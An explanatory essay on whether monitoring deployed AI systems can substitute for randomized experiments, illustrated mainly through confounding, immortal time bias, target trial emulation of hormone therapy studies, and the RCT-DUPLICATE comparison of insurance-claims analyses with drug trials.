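# Can Observing AI Systems After Release Replace Controlled Safety Experiments?

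## What monitoring and experiments can each show

Monitoring is the collection and analysis of data on a released product, without any control over who uses it. Regulators monitor drugs and vaccines because trials before approval can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. AI developers face a similar problem. They now commonly test systems before release, but according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most of these tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

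Tests before release also have to end, so an evaluation that lasts a month will miss a harm that takes two years to appear. A long experiment in which one group goes without the system could detect such a harm, but it becomes hard to run once the system is popular. People in the comparison group miss out on any benefits of the system, some of them will get access to it elsewhere, and the results may arrive after the developer has replaced the model. This raises the question of whether developers and regulators could learn the same things by releasing the system and observing what happens. People also disagree about whether they should rely on deployment in this way.

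### Slow-acting failures

A slow-acting failure is a harm from an AI system that becomes visible only after longer exposure than tests usually allow. These harms range from fairly modest, such as a doctor losing skill after months of working with an AI assistant, to very large.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a large-scale failure that monitoring could miss. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful for goals that people can measure over short periods, but helps less with goals that are hard to measure. For instance, it is easier to measure reported crime than to measure how much crime the police prevent. If automated systems try hard enough to lower reported crime, it will eventually fall because the police hide their failures and suppress complaints. People would notice and fix such problems for a while, until the fixes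 became too complicated for them. Christiano doubted that there would be a single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and taxes. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked. In the early stages, growth and public services might look excellent, in which case the usual indicators would rise while people lost influence.

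Both accounts are scenarios argued from incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for their shared assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. "Slow" is also relative, since Christiano wrote in replies to readers of his post that the phase he described could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps about a year. If he is right, a monitoring programme that needs three years to detect a trend would be too slow to help.

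### When the test happens, and who decides on exposure

Whether a study is an experiment or monitoring is a separate question from whether it takes place before or after release. In a controlled experiment, investigators decide what is exposed to the system and under what conditions. Experiments with people are usually randomized trials, in which investigators assign the system at random so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. In an observational study, investigators record who was exposed without assigning anyone.

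Observation and controlled experiments can each happen before or after release. An A/B test is a controlled experiment on live users, in which a company gives one version of its product to a random share of accounts and another version to the rest. A company that lets its staff use an unreleased model as they please and counts their complaints is observing before release. A developer that has already launched a product can therefore still run experiments. For example, it could withhold a new memory feature from a random tenth of accounts for a year to keep a fair comparison group, which usage logs alone could not provide.

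Different forms of monitoring can reveal different things. The simplest collects spontaneous reports, which are accounts of single events of suspected harm that users, doctors or companies send in. The reports don't show how many people were exposed, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. They suit harms that are sudden and easy to connect with the product. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that AI incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues relay a harder problem from the literature, which is that a harm may be spread so thinly across thousands of people that no individual case reveals it.

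In active surveillance, investigators define a population, such as the members of a health insurer, and repeatedly check its records for outcomes they named in advance. Because they know the size of the population, they can calculate how often each outcome occurs. A rate higher than expected is a signal, which is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show causation. With AI, it is difficult to link use to outcomes because the developer holds the chat logs while others hold the diagnoses or exam results. Rao and colleagues cite a caution from the builders of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, that chat data do not reveal the full effects on society.

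Aggregate trends, such as employment by age group or the national rate of depression, cover everybody but usually don't show who used which AI system. They are the natural place to look for the harms that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and those researchers propose tracking new measures, including AI's share of GDP and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans make. NIST's definition of monitoring excludes societal indicators and broad economic trends. To keep monitoring tractable, Rao and colleagues limit it to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They do keep a category for large-scale impacts, but workshop participants were still asking how to define "impact".

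### The effect, and the difference that was there anyway

Suppose that monitoring finds more depression among the users of a chatbot than among non-users. Let *a* be the share of users who are depressed and *b* the share of non-users. Let *c* be the share of those same users who would have been depressed if they had never used the chatbot. Then

*a* − *b* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *b*)

or, in words:

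observed difference = effect on the exposed + difference that would have existed anyway

The equation is always true because *c* cancels out. But *c* is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened to the same people without the exposure, so nobody can observe it.

Suppose that 12% of chatbot users and 8% of non-users are depressed, but that 11% of the users would have been depressed without the chatbot, perhaps because lonely people are more likely to use one. Of the observed difference of 4 percentage points, 1 point is the chatbot's effect and the other 3 are bias. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to the chatbot would overstate the harm fourfold. Collecting data from ten million users would not correct the error, because it would give the same 4 points with a smaller margin of error.

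Bias can also hide a harm. If we change the invented figures so that only 5% of users would have been depressed without the chatbot, and the chatbot raises that to 8%, users have the same rate as non-users. Monitoring then shows no difference between the groups, even though the chatbot has increased depression among users by 3 percentage points.

Real data produce absurd results in the same way. *QTM 385*, a set of course notes on experimental methods, compares 7,774 people who had used a hospital with 90,049 who had not, on a health scale where higher is better. The hospital users averaged 3.21 and the others 3.93. Ill people are more likely to go to hospital, so few people would conclude that hospitals ruin health. Analysts studying a new technology have much less common knowledge to help them avoid this kind of mistake.

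Economists often call the second term, *c* − *b*, selection bias, as the teaching notes *difference in means* do. Epidemiologists would more often call it confounding, meaning a difference between exposed and unexposed groups that also affects the outcome and so distorts the comparison. They keep "selection bias" for distortion that arises because who enters the data depends on the exposure or the outcome. For example, a participant in NIST's workshops said that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer may be the unhappy ones.

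Randomization makes *c* and *b* equal, apart from luck. Chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the two groups would have had the same rate of depression without it, and *b* can stand in for *c*. The subtraction is the same as before. *Unconfoundedness*, a chapter of an online textbook, stresses that a statistical model alone cannot remove the bias; how people came to be exposed has to justify the comparison.

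### When observational data can support a causal claim

Without randomization, investigators have to build *c* out of unexposed people who resemble the exposed ones. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, shows the method on a made-up study of 20 heart patients. Thirteen received a transplant and seven of them died. Of the seven who received none, three died. The ratio of the two risks is 1.26, as if transplants killed people. But the investigators had drawn lots for the hearts with better odds for patients in critical condition, so that 9 of the 12 critical patients got one, against 4 of the 8 others. Among critical patients, two thirds died with or without a transplant. Among the rest, a quarter died either way. Weighting these risks by the make-up of the whole group gives

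(2/3 × 0.6) + (1/4 × 0.4) = 0.5

for both treatments, and a ratio of exactly 1. The apparent harm came entirely from confounding, and the analyst could remove it only because someone had written down which patients were critical.

An observational study assumes that, among people who are alike on everything in the records, exposure was effectively random. This condition is called no unmeasured confounding. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) say that investigators generally cannot establish whether it holds. Investigators can look for warning signs, such as an apparent effect on an outcome that the exposure could not plausibly influence, which suggests that the groups differed from the start. Hernán and Robins add that confounding may be especially serious when a treatment is compared with no treatment rather than with another treatment. Comparing users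 of an AI system with non-users is a comparison of the first kind.

A second condition is overlap, which means that the study must include both exposed and unexposed people of every kind. One standard adjustment weights each person by 1 divided by the probability of the exposure that person actually had. If half of all law students avoid a chatbot, each abstainer counts as two students. If 2% avoid it, each counts as fifty, and the estimate depends on a few people who are probably unusual in other ways too. If nobody avoids it, there are no abstainers to weight, and investigators cannot estimate how law students would have fared without the chatbot. They can still compare heavy with light users, or early with late adopters, but those comparisons answer narrower questions. Slow-acting failures are especially hard to study this way, because the unexposed group is largest just after release,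 before the harm has appeared, and may be gone by the time it does.

The exposure must also be well defined. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a study of paracetamol for chronic pain in which some participants take a dose weekly and others daily. "Uses AI" is a far vaguer exposure, covering both a student who checks grammar twice a term and one who talks to a companion bot every night. The model behind either product may also change several times during the study.

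Finally, one person's exposure must not affect another person's outcome. *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of lecture notes from Oxford, gives vaccines and classroom-wide treatments as cases where such spillover can occur. Many of the suspected harms of AI seem to spill over in this way. A junior programmer who never touches an AI tool can still lose a job offer because the firm's senior programmers use one, and a study that counts him as unexposed will understate the harm. According to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman thinks this worry is overdone because investigators can now model spillovers directly. The post's author agrees, but describes the task as an ill-posed inverse problem that needs "reasonable priors", which means the answer depends partly on what the analyst assumed beforehand.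 Such assumptions may be adequate for vaccines, where people know a good deal about how infections spread, but they are harder to justify for labour markets.

### What randomized trials miss

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start but guarantees little else. The result still depends on how long the investigators follow people. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with an invented trial of antibiotics for elderly patients with plague. The drug cuts deaths by 95% over one year but has no effect on mortality over a hundred years, because everyone has died by then. Follow-up can also be too short to detect slow-acting failures. A four-week trial can correctly find no harm, but it provides no evidence about the third year.

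People who agree to take part in a trial may also differ from those most at risk. A trial measures the outcome its designers chose, often one that was easy to collect. Christiano's worry applies to experiments as much as to policing, because a company can run flawless A/B tests on reported satisfaction and still optimize its product towards something bad for its users.

Spillovers distort trials too. If a lottery gives half of a town's jobseekers an AI tool for writing applications, the winners may get more interviews at the losers' expense, and the trial will show a benefit even if the town as a whole gained nothing. Investigators can get around this by randomizing whole schools or towns, but they cannot randomize a whole economy. Hernán and Robins explain how observational data can imitate a trial, but they explicitly leave aside interference between people and the effects of scaling up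 a treatment.

Many trials never happen because randomized experiments are, as *Causal Inference* puts it, "often unethical, impractical, or untimely". A heart transplant trial would take several years, patients in the control group might refuse to go without a transplant, and doctors would have to make treatment decisions before the results came in. A chatbot trial has a milder version of this problem with control groups, since anyone in the control group can open a rival product on a phone.

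### Four questions for each case

Whether monitoring can do an experiment's work depends on the product, the harm and the records that happen to exist. Four questions bring out the differences between cases:

1. Is there a comparable unexposed group? Without one, *c* is guesswork.
2. Can investigators trace the harm to the system? Other causes may have changed at the same time, and where people act on a system's predictions they may alter the very outcome it predicted, an effect called performativity.
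3. How long does detection take? The detection delay runs from the start of a harm to its recognition by someone able to act, so a correct finding that nobody in authority accepts does not end it.
4. Did a randomized trial answer the question better, or would one have done so? The fair comparison is with a trial that someone could actually have run, with its real length, participants and outcomes.

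## Hormone therapy and the repair of misleading cohort studies

Around menopause, a woman's ovaries stop producing most of their estrogen. Hormone therapy replaces it, mainly to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because estrogen alone raises the risk of cancer in the lining of the uterus. During the 1980s and 1990s, many doctors came to believe that the treatment also protected the heart. Their evidence came mostly from cohort studies, in which investigators follow a group of people for years and compare those who take a treatment with those who don't. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to Suissa's *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (2012).

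In 2002 a large randomized trial contradicted the cohort studies. Epidemiologists later got much closer to the trial's result by reanalyzing data from one of the same cohorts, changing only how they set up the comparison.

### Two opposite answers

The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 female nurses in the United States answered a questionnaire about their health and their use of hormones. Investigators sent a new questionnaire every two years and checked reported heart attacks against medical records. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 of these women after menopause, none with known heart disease at entry to the analysis. Women currently taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of coronary heart disease (heart attacks and deaths from diseased heart arteries)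 of women who had never taken them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well after allowing for chance, was 0.52 to 0.71. For estrogen plus progestin, the relative risk was 0.64 (0.49–0.85). Other cohort studies also found lower risk among users, and a 1998 meta-analysis that Suissa cites gave a pooled relative risk of 0.66 for the combination.

Few monitoring programmes could collect better data. The investigators followed the nurses for twenty years, stayed in touch with more than 90% of them and recorded 1,258 coronary events.

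The Women's Health Initiative tested the same belief in a randomized trial. Between 1993 and 1998, its investigators enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and gave 8,506 a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 a placebo. They planned to follow the women for 8.5 years, but in May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the trial's safety board recommended stopping it because the evidence of harm from breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29 (1.02–1.63). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which new cases occur in two groups, so women on hormones developed heart disease at a 29% higher rate than women on the placebo.

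The absolute risks were small. Each year, 37 of every 10,000 women on hormones developed coronary heart disease, compared with 30 of every 10,000 on placebo. Per 10,000 women each year, the hormone group also had about 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Deaths were about equal in the two groups.

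The trial gave much better evidence against protection than for harm. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports a final hazard ratio of 1.24, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.54. Correcting for the board's repeated looks at the data lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.97, but a reduction of 35 or 40% is still far outside either interval. The laboratory results had been misleading too, since after a year the hormones had lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 12.7% relative to placebo and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 7.3%.

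The Women's Health Initiative trial was also faster than the nurses' study. Its board noticed small but consistent cardiovascular harms late in 1999, about six years after enrolment began. By then the nurses' investigators had been collecting data for more than twenty years, and their estimate still suggested that hormone therapy was protective. In 1998, investigators in an earlier trial of 2,763 women with heart disease had already found no overall benefit and more coronary events in the first year.

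### Why the cohort gave the wrong answer

One explanation is confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off than those who did not. In the nurses' data, users were leaner and smoked less. When Grodstein and colleagues adjusted for these and other risk factors, the relative risk rose from 0.54 to 0.61, closing a small part of the gap with the trial's result. They argued that further confounding was unlikely because all the participants were nurses with medical knowledge and access to care. Restricting the analysis to women who saw a doctor regularly, or to those with no cardiovascular risk factors, had barely changed the results.

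Confounding would have to be very strong to account for the whole gap. If the combination multiplied risk by 1.24 and the cohort showed 0.64, then users' underlying risk must have been about half that of never-users of the same age, weight and smoking habits (0.64 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.52). The stroke results are also evidence against this explanation. Grodstein and colleagues found that women on the combination had 1.45 times the stroke risk of never-users, almost the same as the 1.41 later found in the trial. Smoking and high blood pressure cause both strokes and heart attacks, so a health advantage large enough to halve coronary risk should also have lowered stroke risk.

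A second explanation is that the cohort compared current users with never-users. If hormones do most of their harm soon after a woman starts taking them, most current users will already have come through the dangerous period. In the trial's first year, 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed coronary heart disease. In the third and fourth years together, the counts were 45 and 42. But the fifth year had 23 cases against 9, and the Writing Group found no statistically clear trend over time. The final report still gave a hazard ratio of 1.81 (1.09–3.01) for the first year, well above the average for the whole trial.

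This can make a harm look like a benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones on the same day and 10,000 similar women do not. In each group, 1,000 women have fragile arteries and a 10% chance of a heart attack each year, while the other 9,000 have a 1% chance. Hormones raise the fragile women's risk to 40% in the first year and have no effect on anyone after that.

| | Started hormones | Never started |
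|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 490 | 190 |
| Women without a heart attack at the start of year 2 | 9,510 | 9,810 |
| Fragile women among them | 600 | 900 |
| Heart attacks in year 2 | 149 | 179 |
| Risk in year 2 | 1.57% | 1.83% |

An investigator who enrols women at the start of year 2, and excludes anyone who has had a heart attack, will find that current users have 14% less risk than never-users, even though hormones caused 270 additional heart attacks over the two years together. The cohort omits the 300 extra heart attacks in year 1. Those heart attacks also removed so many fragile women from the hormone group that the women who remain look unusually healthy. This example has no confounding, since the two groups were identical on the first day.

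The nurses' study was open to this bias. More than half of the follow-up time among current users came from women who had already taken hormones for at least five years. The investigators classified each woman by what she had reported at the start of each two-year period, so a nurse who began hormones in March and had a heart attack in October, between questionnaires, would have counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues looked for early harm because they knew of the 1998 trial, but they found that the newest users had 0.40 times the risk of never-users. That estimate was based on nine coronary events, and they warned that they could learn little about the first months of use from questionnaires two years apart.

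Third, the trial enrolled older women. Their average age was 63 and two thirds were at least 60, whereas most women in the cohorts had started hormones around menopause. Some researchers think that estrogen slows the early build-up of plaque in the arteries but does harm once plaque is there. In that case, the results of the trial and the cohorts could both be roughly right for the women they studied. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) gives the trial's counts for women within ten years of menopause: 31 coronary cases among 2,782 on hormones and 34 among 2,712 on placebo. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 157 cases among 5,724 women on hormones and 113 among 5,390 on placebo. So the excess was concentrated in the women further from menopause, but the women closer to it did not have a reduction anywhere near the 36% in the nurses' data.

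Suissa puts more weight on a different error, immortal time bias, which he says affected many of the cohort studies. His example is steroid inhalers for chronic lung disease. Investigators in Canada had classed patients as users if they collected an inhaler within 90 days of leaving hospital. A patient who died on day 20 without collecting one was classed as a non-user, so nobody in the user group could die before their first prescription. When Suissa and his co-workers repeated this analysis on 979 patients in Saskatchewan, inhalers appeared to cut deaths and readmissions by 31%. Once they counted each patient as unexposed until the day of the first prescription, the apparent benefit disappeared (hazard ratio 1.00). This error probably matters less for the nurses' study, where the investigators classified each woman's hormone use before counting her heart attacks.

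### Writing down the trial first

An analyst could correct each of these errors separately but might easily miss one. Target trial emulation is more systematic. The analyst writes the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as the observational data allow. Hernán and Robins divide the protocol into seven components. In their example, an analyst uses health insurance records to imitate a trial of how estrogen plus progestin affects the risk of breast cancer over five years.

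| Component | In the imagined trial | In the insurance records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormones in the past two years | Apply the same rules, using only what happened before follow-up starts |
| Treatment strategies | Start the hormones and stay on them unless a serious illness intervenes, or take none | Sort women by whether they started; leave out those who started another therapy, such as estrogen alone |
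| Assignment | Chance decides, and the women know which group they are in | Adjust for recorded differences between starters and non-starters |
| Follow-up | From randomization until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | The same, from the moment a woman is eligible and starts or does not start |
| Outcome | Breast cancer that an oncologist has diagnosed | Diagnosis codes, after checking a sample against medical records |
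| Causal contrast | The effect of assignment to a strategy, and the effect of following it | The effect of starting, and the effect of continuing |
| Analysis plan | Compare five-year risks, adjusting for the reasons why women leave the study or abandon their strategy | The same, plus the adjustment for differences at the start |

The second component alone rules out the comparison between current hormone users and never-users that misled the nurses' investigators. That comparison doesn't correspond to any trial, even a hypothetical one, because a trial can't randomly assign a woman to have already taken hormones for five years without a heart attack.

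The fourth component requires a clear "time zero", the moment when a woman meets the eligibility rules, enters a treatment group and begins follow-up. In a real trial, all three happen at almost the same time. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues trace several biases in observational research, including immortal time bias, to analyses in which they happen at different times.

Choosing time zero is easy for a woman who starts hormones but harder for one who does not. Someone who stays eligible from age 51 to 65 could enter as a non-starter at any point in those years. Hernán and Robins suggest either picking one eligible date, perhaps at random, or starting a new trial every month or every two years. With repeated trials, a woman can be a non-starter in several and a starter in a later one. Because the same woman can appear more than once, the analyst has to correct the margins of error.

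The time people need to begin a treatment creates another problem. Suppose that the protocol gives women three months to start hormones, and one dies in the second month without having started. Her record is consistent with both the "start" and "never start" groups, so the analyst can put a copy in each and count her death in both. If another woman, whose record was also copied, starts hormones in month three, the analyst stops following her copy in the "never start" group at that point and gives more weight to similar women who remain in it. This keeps early deaths from being concentrated in one group. But because both groups contain the same people at the start, the analyst can estimate only the effect of following a strategy, not of being assigned to it.

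The third component still assumes no unmeasured confounding. An analyst can look for such confounding by emulating a reversed trial, in which current users either stop or continue. If starting hormones and stopping them both appear to prevent heart attacks, at least one comparison must be unfair. Insurance records also can't imitate a placebo group, so doctors who know that a patient takes hormones may search harder for breast cancer and find more of it, even if the hormones have no effect.

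### The nurses' data, analysed again

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, applied this approach to the Nurses' Health Study. They treated each questionnaire as the start of a new trial and compared eligible women who started estrogen plus progestin with eligible women who did not. They kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later, as in an "intention-to-treat" analysis of a randomized trial.

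The apparent protection largely disappeared. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92–2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78–1.18) for the entire follow-up. In the first two years of the real trial, 80 of the 8,506 women on hormones and 51 of the 8,102 on placebo developed coronary heart disease, a ratio of about 1.5. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap between the nurses' study and the trial. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, likewise judged that trials and cohorts agreed on an early rise in coronary risk and a later rise in breast cancer.

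This is good evidence that the original design was a large part of the problem. Both analyses of the nurses relied on women's own choices about hormones, yet the estimate moved from 0.64 to about 1. Unmeasured confounding may explain some of the difference between 0.96 and the trial's 1.24, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The analysis is weaker evidence that observation could have discovered the harm, because the interval for the first two years includes both a slight reduction in risk and a doubling. If someone had published the same analysis in 2000, doctors would have had good reason to stop prescribing hormones to protect the heart, since it no longer showed a benefit, but they could not have been confident that the treatment was dangerous. That might have been enough for many decisions about prevention, because healthy women have little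 reason to take a drug with other risks and no clear benefit.

The other weakness is that Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they did the work. An analyst makes many reasonable choices about who is eligible, which factors to adjust for and how long to follow people, and knowing the trial's result can influence those choices even when the analyst is honest. A better test would be to publish the emulated result before the trial's result is known. One success is also weak evidence of how often the method works.

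The trial's own estimate also needs interpretation, because about 40% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them and some of the placebo group obtained hormones from their own doctors. An intention-to-treat analysis counts these women in their original groups, which usually makes a treatment's effects look smaller. When Hernán and colleagues adjusted the nurses' data for whether women kept to their initial choice, the hazard ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61 (0.97–2.66). A 2010 reanalysis of the trial, reported by I.M. Matters, gave 2.36 (1.55–3.62) for two years of continuous use.

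Such adjustments bring back the risk of confounding, because women who keep taking a tablet may differ from women who stop. In *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues avoid this by using only the random assignment. Assignment to hormones raised the share of women who took them for at least a year by 82 percentage points. If assignment affected health only by changing who took hormones, then dividing each effect of assignment by 0.82 gives the effect of treatment on women who took hormones because they were assigned to them. For the trial's combined index of serious outcomes, this raises the estimate from 119 extra events per 10,000 women assigned to hormones to 145 per 10,000 women treated. The estimated benefits, including the reductions in hip fractures and colorectal cancer, also grow by 22%.

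### The dispute over younger women

Hormone use fell quickly after 2002. Angrist and colleagues report that it dropped from 39% of US women aged 52 to 65 in 2001 to 8% in 2009. Some doctors thought this was an overreaction because the trial had enrolled few women in their early fifties with severe symptoms, the group that most often wants treatment. In *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008*, the cardiologist Hodis emphasized the difference between these women and the trial's older participants. He accepted that starting hormones after 60, or more than ten years past menopause, might do more harm than good.

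The evidence that hormones protect younger women's hearts is thin. In the combination trial, the 65 coronary cases among women within ten years of menopause were split almost evenly between the hormone and placebo groups. The emulation of the nurses' data gave a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.61–1.14) for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84–1.48) for the others. If timing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. A separate trial tested the more general claim of protection by giving estrogen alone or placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports 201 coronary events among women on estrogen and 217 on placebo, while Grodstein and colleagues had found a 45% reduction with estrogen alone.

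A trial to settle the question would be expensive because heart attacks are rare at this age. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, about 1.25% of the recently menopausal women on placebo developed coronary heart disease. A trial of the same length would need about 28,000 women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction at the 5% significance level. The Women's Health Initiative had fewer than 2,800 recently menopausal women in each group.

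In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from hormone products for menopause. The agency argued that the warnings reflected a trial of older women and had frightened younger women away from a useful treatment. Critics objected that the agency had consulted a panel mostly of the therapy's supporters instead of a formal advisory committee, and that officials were promoting heart benefits that trials had not established.

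The critics' second objection seems right on the coronary evidence. It is reasonable to tell a 52-year-old woman that the trial found no clear excess of heart disease in women like her, but that finding does not show that hormones prevent it. The trial's investigators made a similar distinction in a 2024 review that Angrist and colleagues quote. They advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease, but supported using them to treat bothersome symptoms in early menopause for women without medical reasons to avoid them.

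### Emulating trials that nobody has run

Since the trial tested one tablet, doctors also need evidence about the patches and newer combinations that women use today. In *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) used Swedish national registers to emulate 138 trials, one beginning each month from July 2007 to December 2018. They included 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 and followed them for two years from the start of each trial. The first emulated trial had only 331 women who started hormones and eight cardiovascular events, too few to be useful alone. All 138 trials together had 77,512 women who started hormones.

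Women who started oral estrogen with a progestin had a hazard ratio of 1.21 (1.00–1.46) for ischaemic heart disease, which includes angina as well as heart attacks. Their risk of blood clots in the veins was 1.6 to 2 times that of non-starters, depending on the regimen. This roughly matches the doubling in the Women's Health Initiative trial. Tibolone, a synthetic hormone that the trial did not test, had a hazard ratio of 1.52 (1.11–2.08) for cardiovascular disease overall.

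These results make it harder to dismiss coronary risk in women in their fifties, at least for tablets during the first two years. The adjustments covered education, region and medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, but not smoking or body weight. If Swedish users were leaner and smoked less, like the American nurses, omitting these factors would make hormones look safer than they are. The omission would therefore not explain the raised risks, but it could hide harm from a product that appeared safe.

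Readers can make this kind of judgement only if the published paper explains what its investigators did. In *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025) therefore presented the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist. They developed it by reviewing published emulations, surveying 18 experts, holding a three-day meeting and testing a draft with 108 people. Under the checklist, investigators should specify the trial they wanted to imitate, show how they matched each part of it to their data, and state the assumptions behind their causal claim. They should also report how the result changes under other assumptions and other choices of design and analysis. The checklist is for studies that emulate trials randomizing individuals to separate groups, and that adjust for differences between the groups at the start. It covers only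 reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still lack data on an important confounder.

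## How observational estimates fare against randomized trials

The reanalysis of the nurses' data came close to the trial's result, but it was a single case and its investigators already knew that result. Two research programmes have made the same kind of comparison many times. One imitated drug trials using health insurance records, and its results often agreed with those of the trials. The other tried to measure the effect of Facebook advertisements without using Facebook's randomized control groups, and its estimates mostly disagreed with the experimental results.

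### Thirty-two drug trials in insurance records

The FDA funded a project called RCT-DUPLICATE to test whether analyses of insurance claims could have led regulators to the same conclusions as randomized trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports results for 32 trials, mostly of drugs for diabetes, blood clots, heart disease and lung disease. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied its eligibility rules, treatments and main outcome as closely as the records allowed, and registered it publicly before comparing outcomes between the treatment groups.

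The team used propensity score matching to deal with confounding. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person receives a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. The team estimated it from more than 100 characteristics, then matched patients who started the trial drug with patients who started the comparison drug and had almost the same score. Matching can change the estimate a great deal. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 0.87 times the rate of serious cardiovascular events of those on placebo. The raw claims data gave a ratio of 0.57, which matching raised to 0.82.

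The team chose several measures of agreement in advance. They also divided the trials into 16 they had managed to imitate closely and 16 they had not.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the trials' estimates and the emulations' | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Emulated estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
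| Gap between the two estimates is small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Some of these measures are lenient. The 75% for statistical significance drops to 56% without the cases where the trial showed only that a drug was no worse than its rival and the claims data suggested it was better. The last measure is easy to satisfy when the estimates are imprecise. For a kidney disease trial that found a ratio of 0.61, the emulation gave 0.80 with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26, and the pair counted as agreeing. The correlation also depends on a few extreme trials, since leaving out one or two of them gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

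On average, the emulations were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but a single emulation could be far off. If a trial found no effect (a ratio of 1.0), its emulation could plausibly have given anything from about 0.7 to 1.5. The test also favoured emulation, because Wang and Schneeweiss had selected trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders they could find in the claims.

### What made an emulation close

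An emulation counted as close if it had a good match for either the comparison treatment or the outcome, and at least a moderate match for the other. The comparison treatment was easiest to match when the trial had tested two active drugs against each other. Doctors do not prescribe placebos, so for placebo trials the team substituted a drug that should have no effect on the outcome. For three diabetes trials, the only substitutes were much cheaper, older drugs. Patients on the expensive new drugs were probably richer, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth. One of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, found no effect (a ratio of 1.00), while its emulation found an apparent benefit (0.81).

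A trial also failed to count as closely emulated if it had any of these features:

- Treatment began in hospital. Claims do not record drugs that patients take there, so the team had to start follow-up at the first prescription after discharge. They missed the drug's early effects and everyone who died before going home.
- Before randomization, the trial gave everyone one of the treatments and kept mainly those who did well on it.
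- Participants had to stop an existing medicine when they entered the trial, which few doctors would ask of a stable patient. The comparison then mixes the effect of the new drug with the effect of losing the old one.
- The drug took a long time to work. Trial staff encourage participants to keep taking their tablets, but ordinary patients often stop. In the three trials of this kind, typical follow-up was 24 to 36 months, against 4 to 18 months in the claims.

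The worst disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. The ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the claims-based emulation. Both results were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. IMPACT required some participants to stop their usual treatment, so the emulation may have measured a different effect.

The explanation is plausible, but Wang and Schneeweiss defined "close" after they had seen how well the emulations performed. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS*, looked for the features that mattered most in 29 of the pairs. Three features (starting in hospital, stopping an existing medicine and delayed effects) accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance. But they chose this combination from 1,024 statistical models fitted to only 29 data points, which makes it easy to find a pattern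 that will not hold elsewhere.

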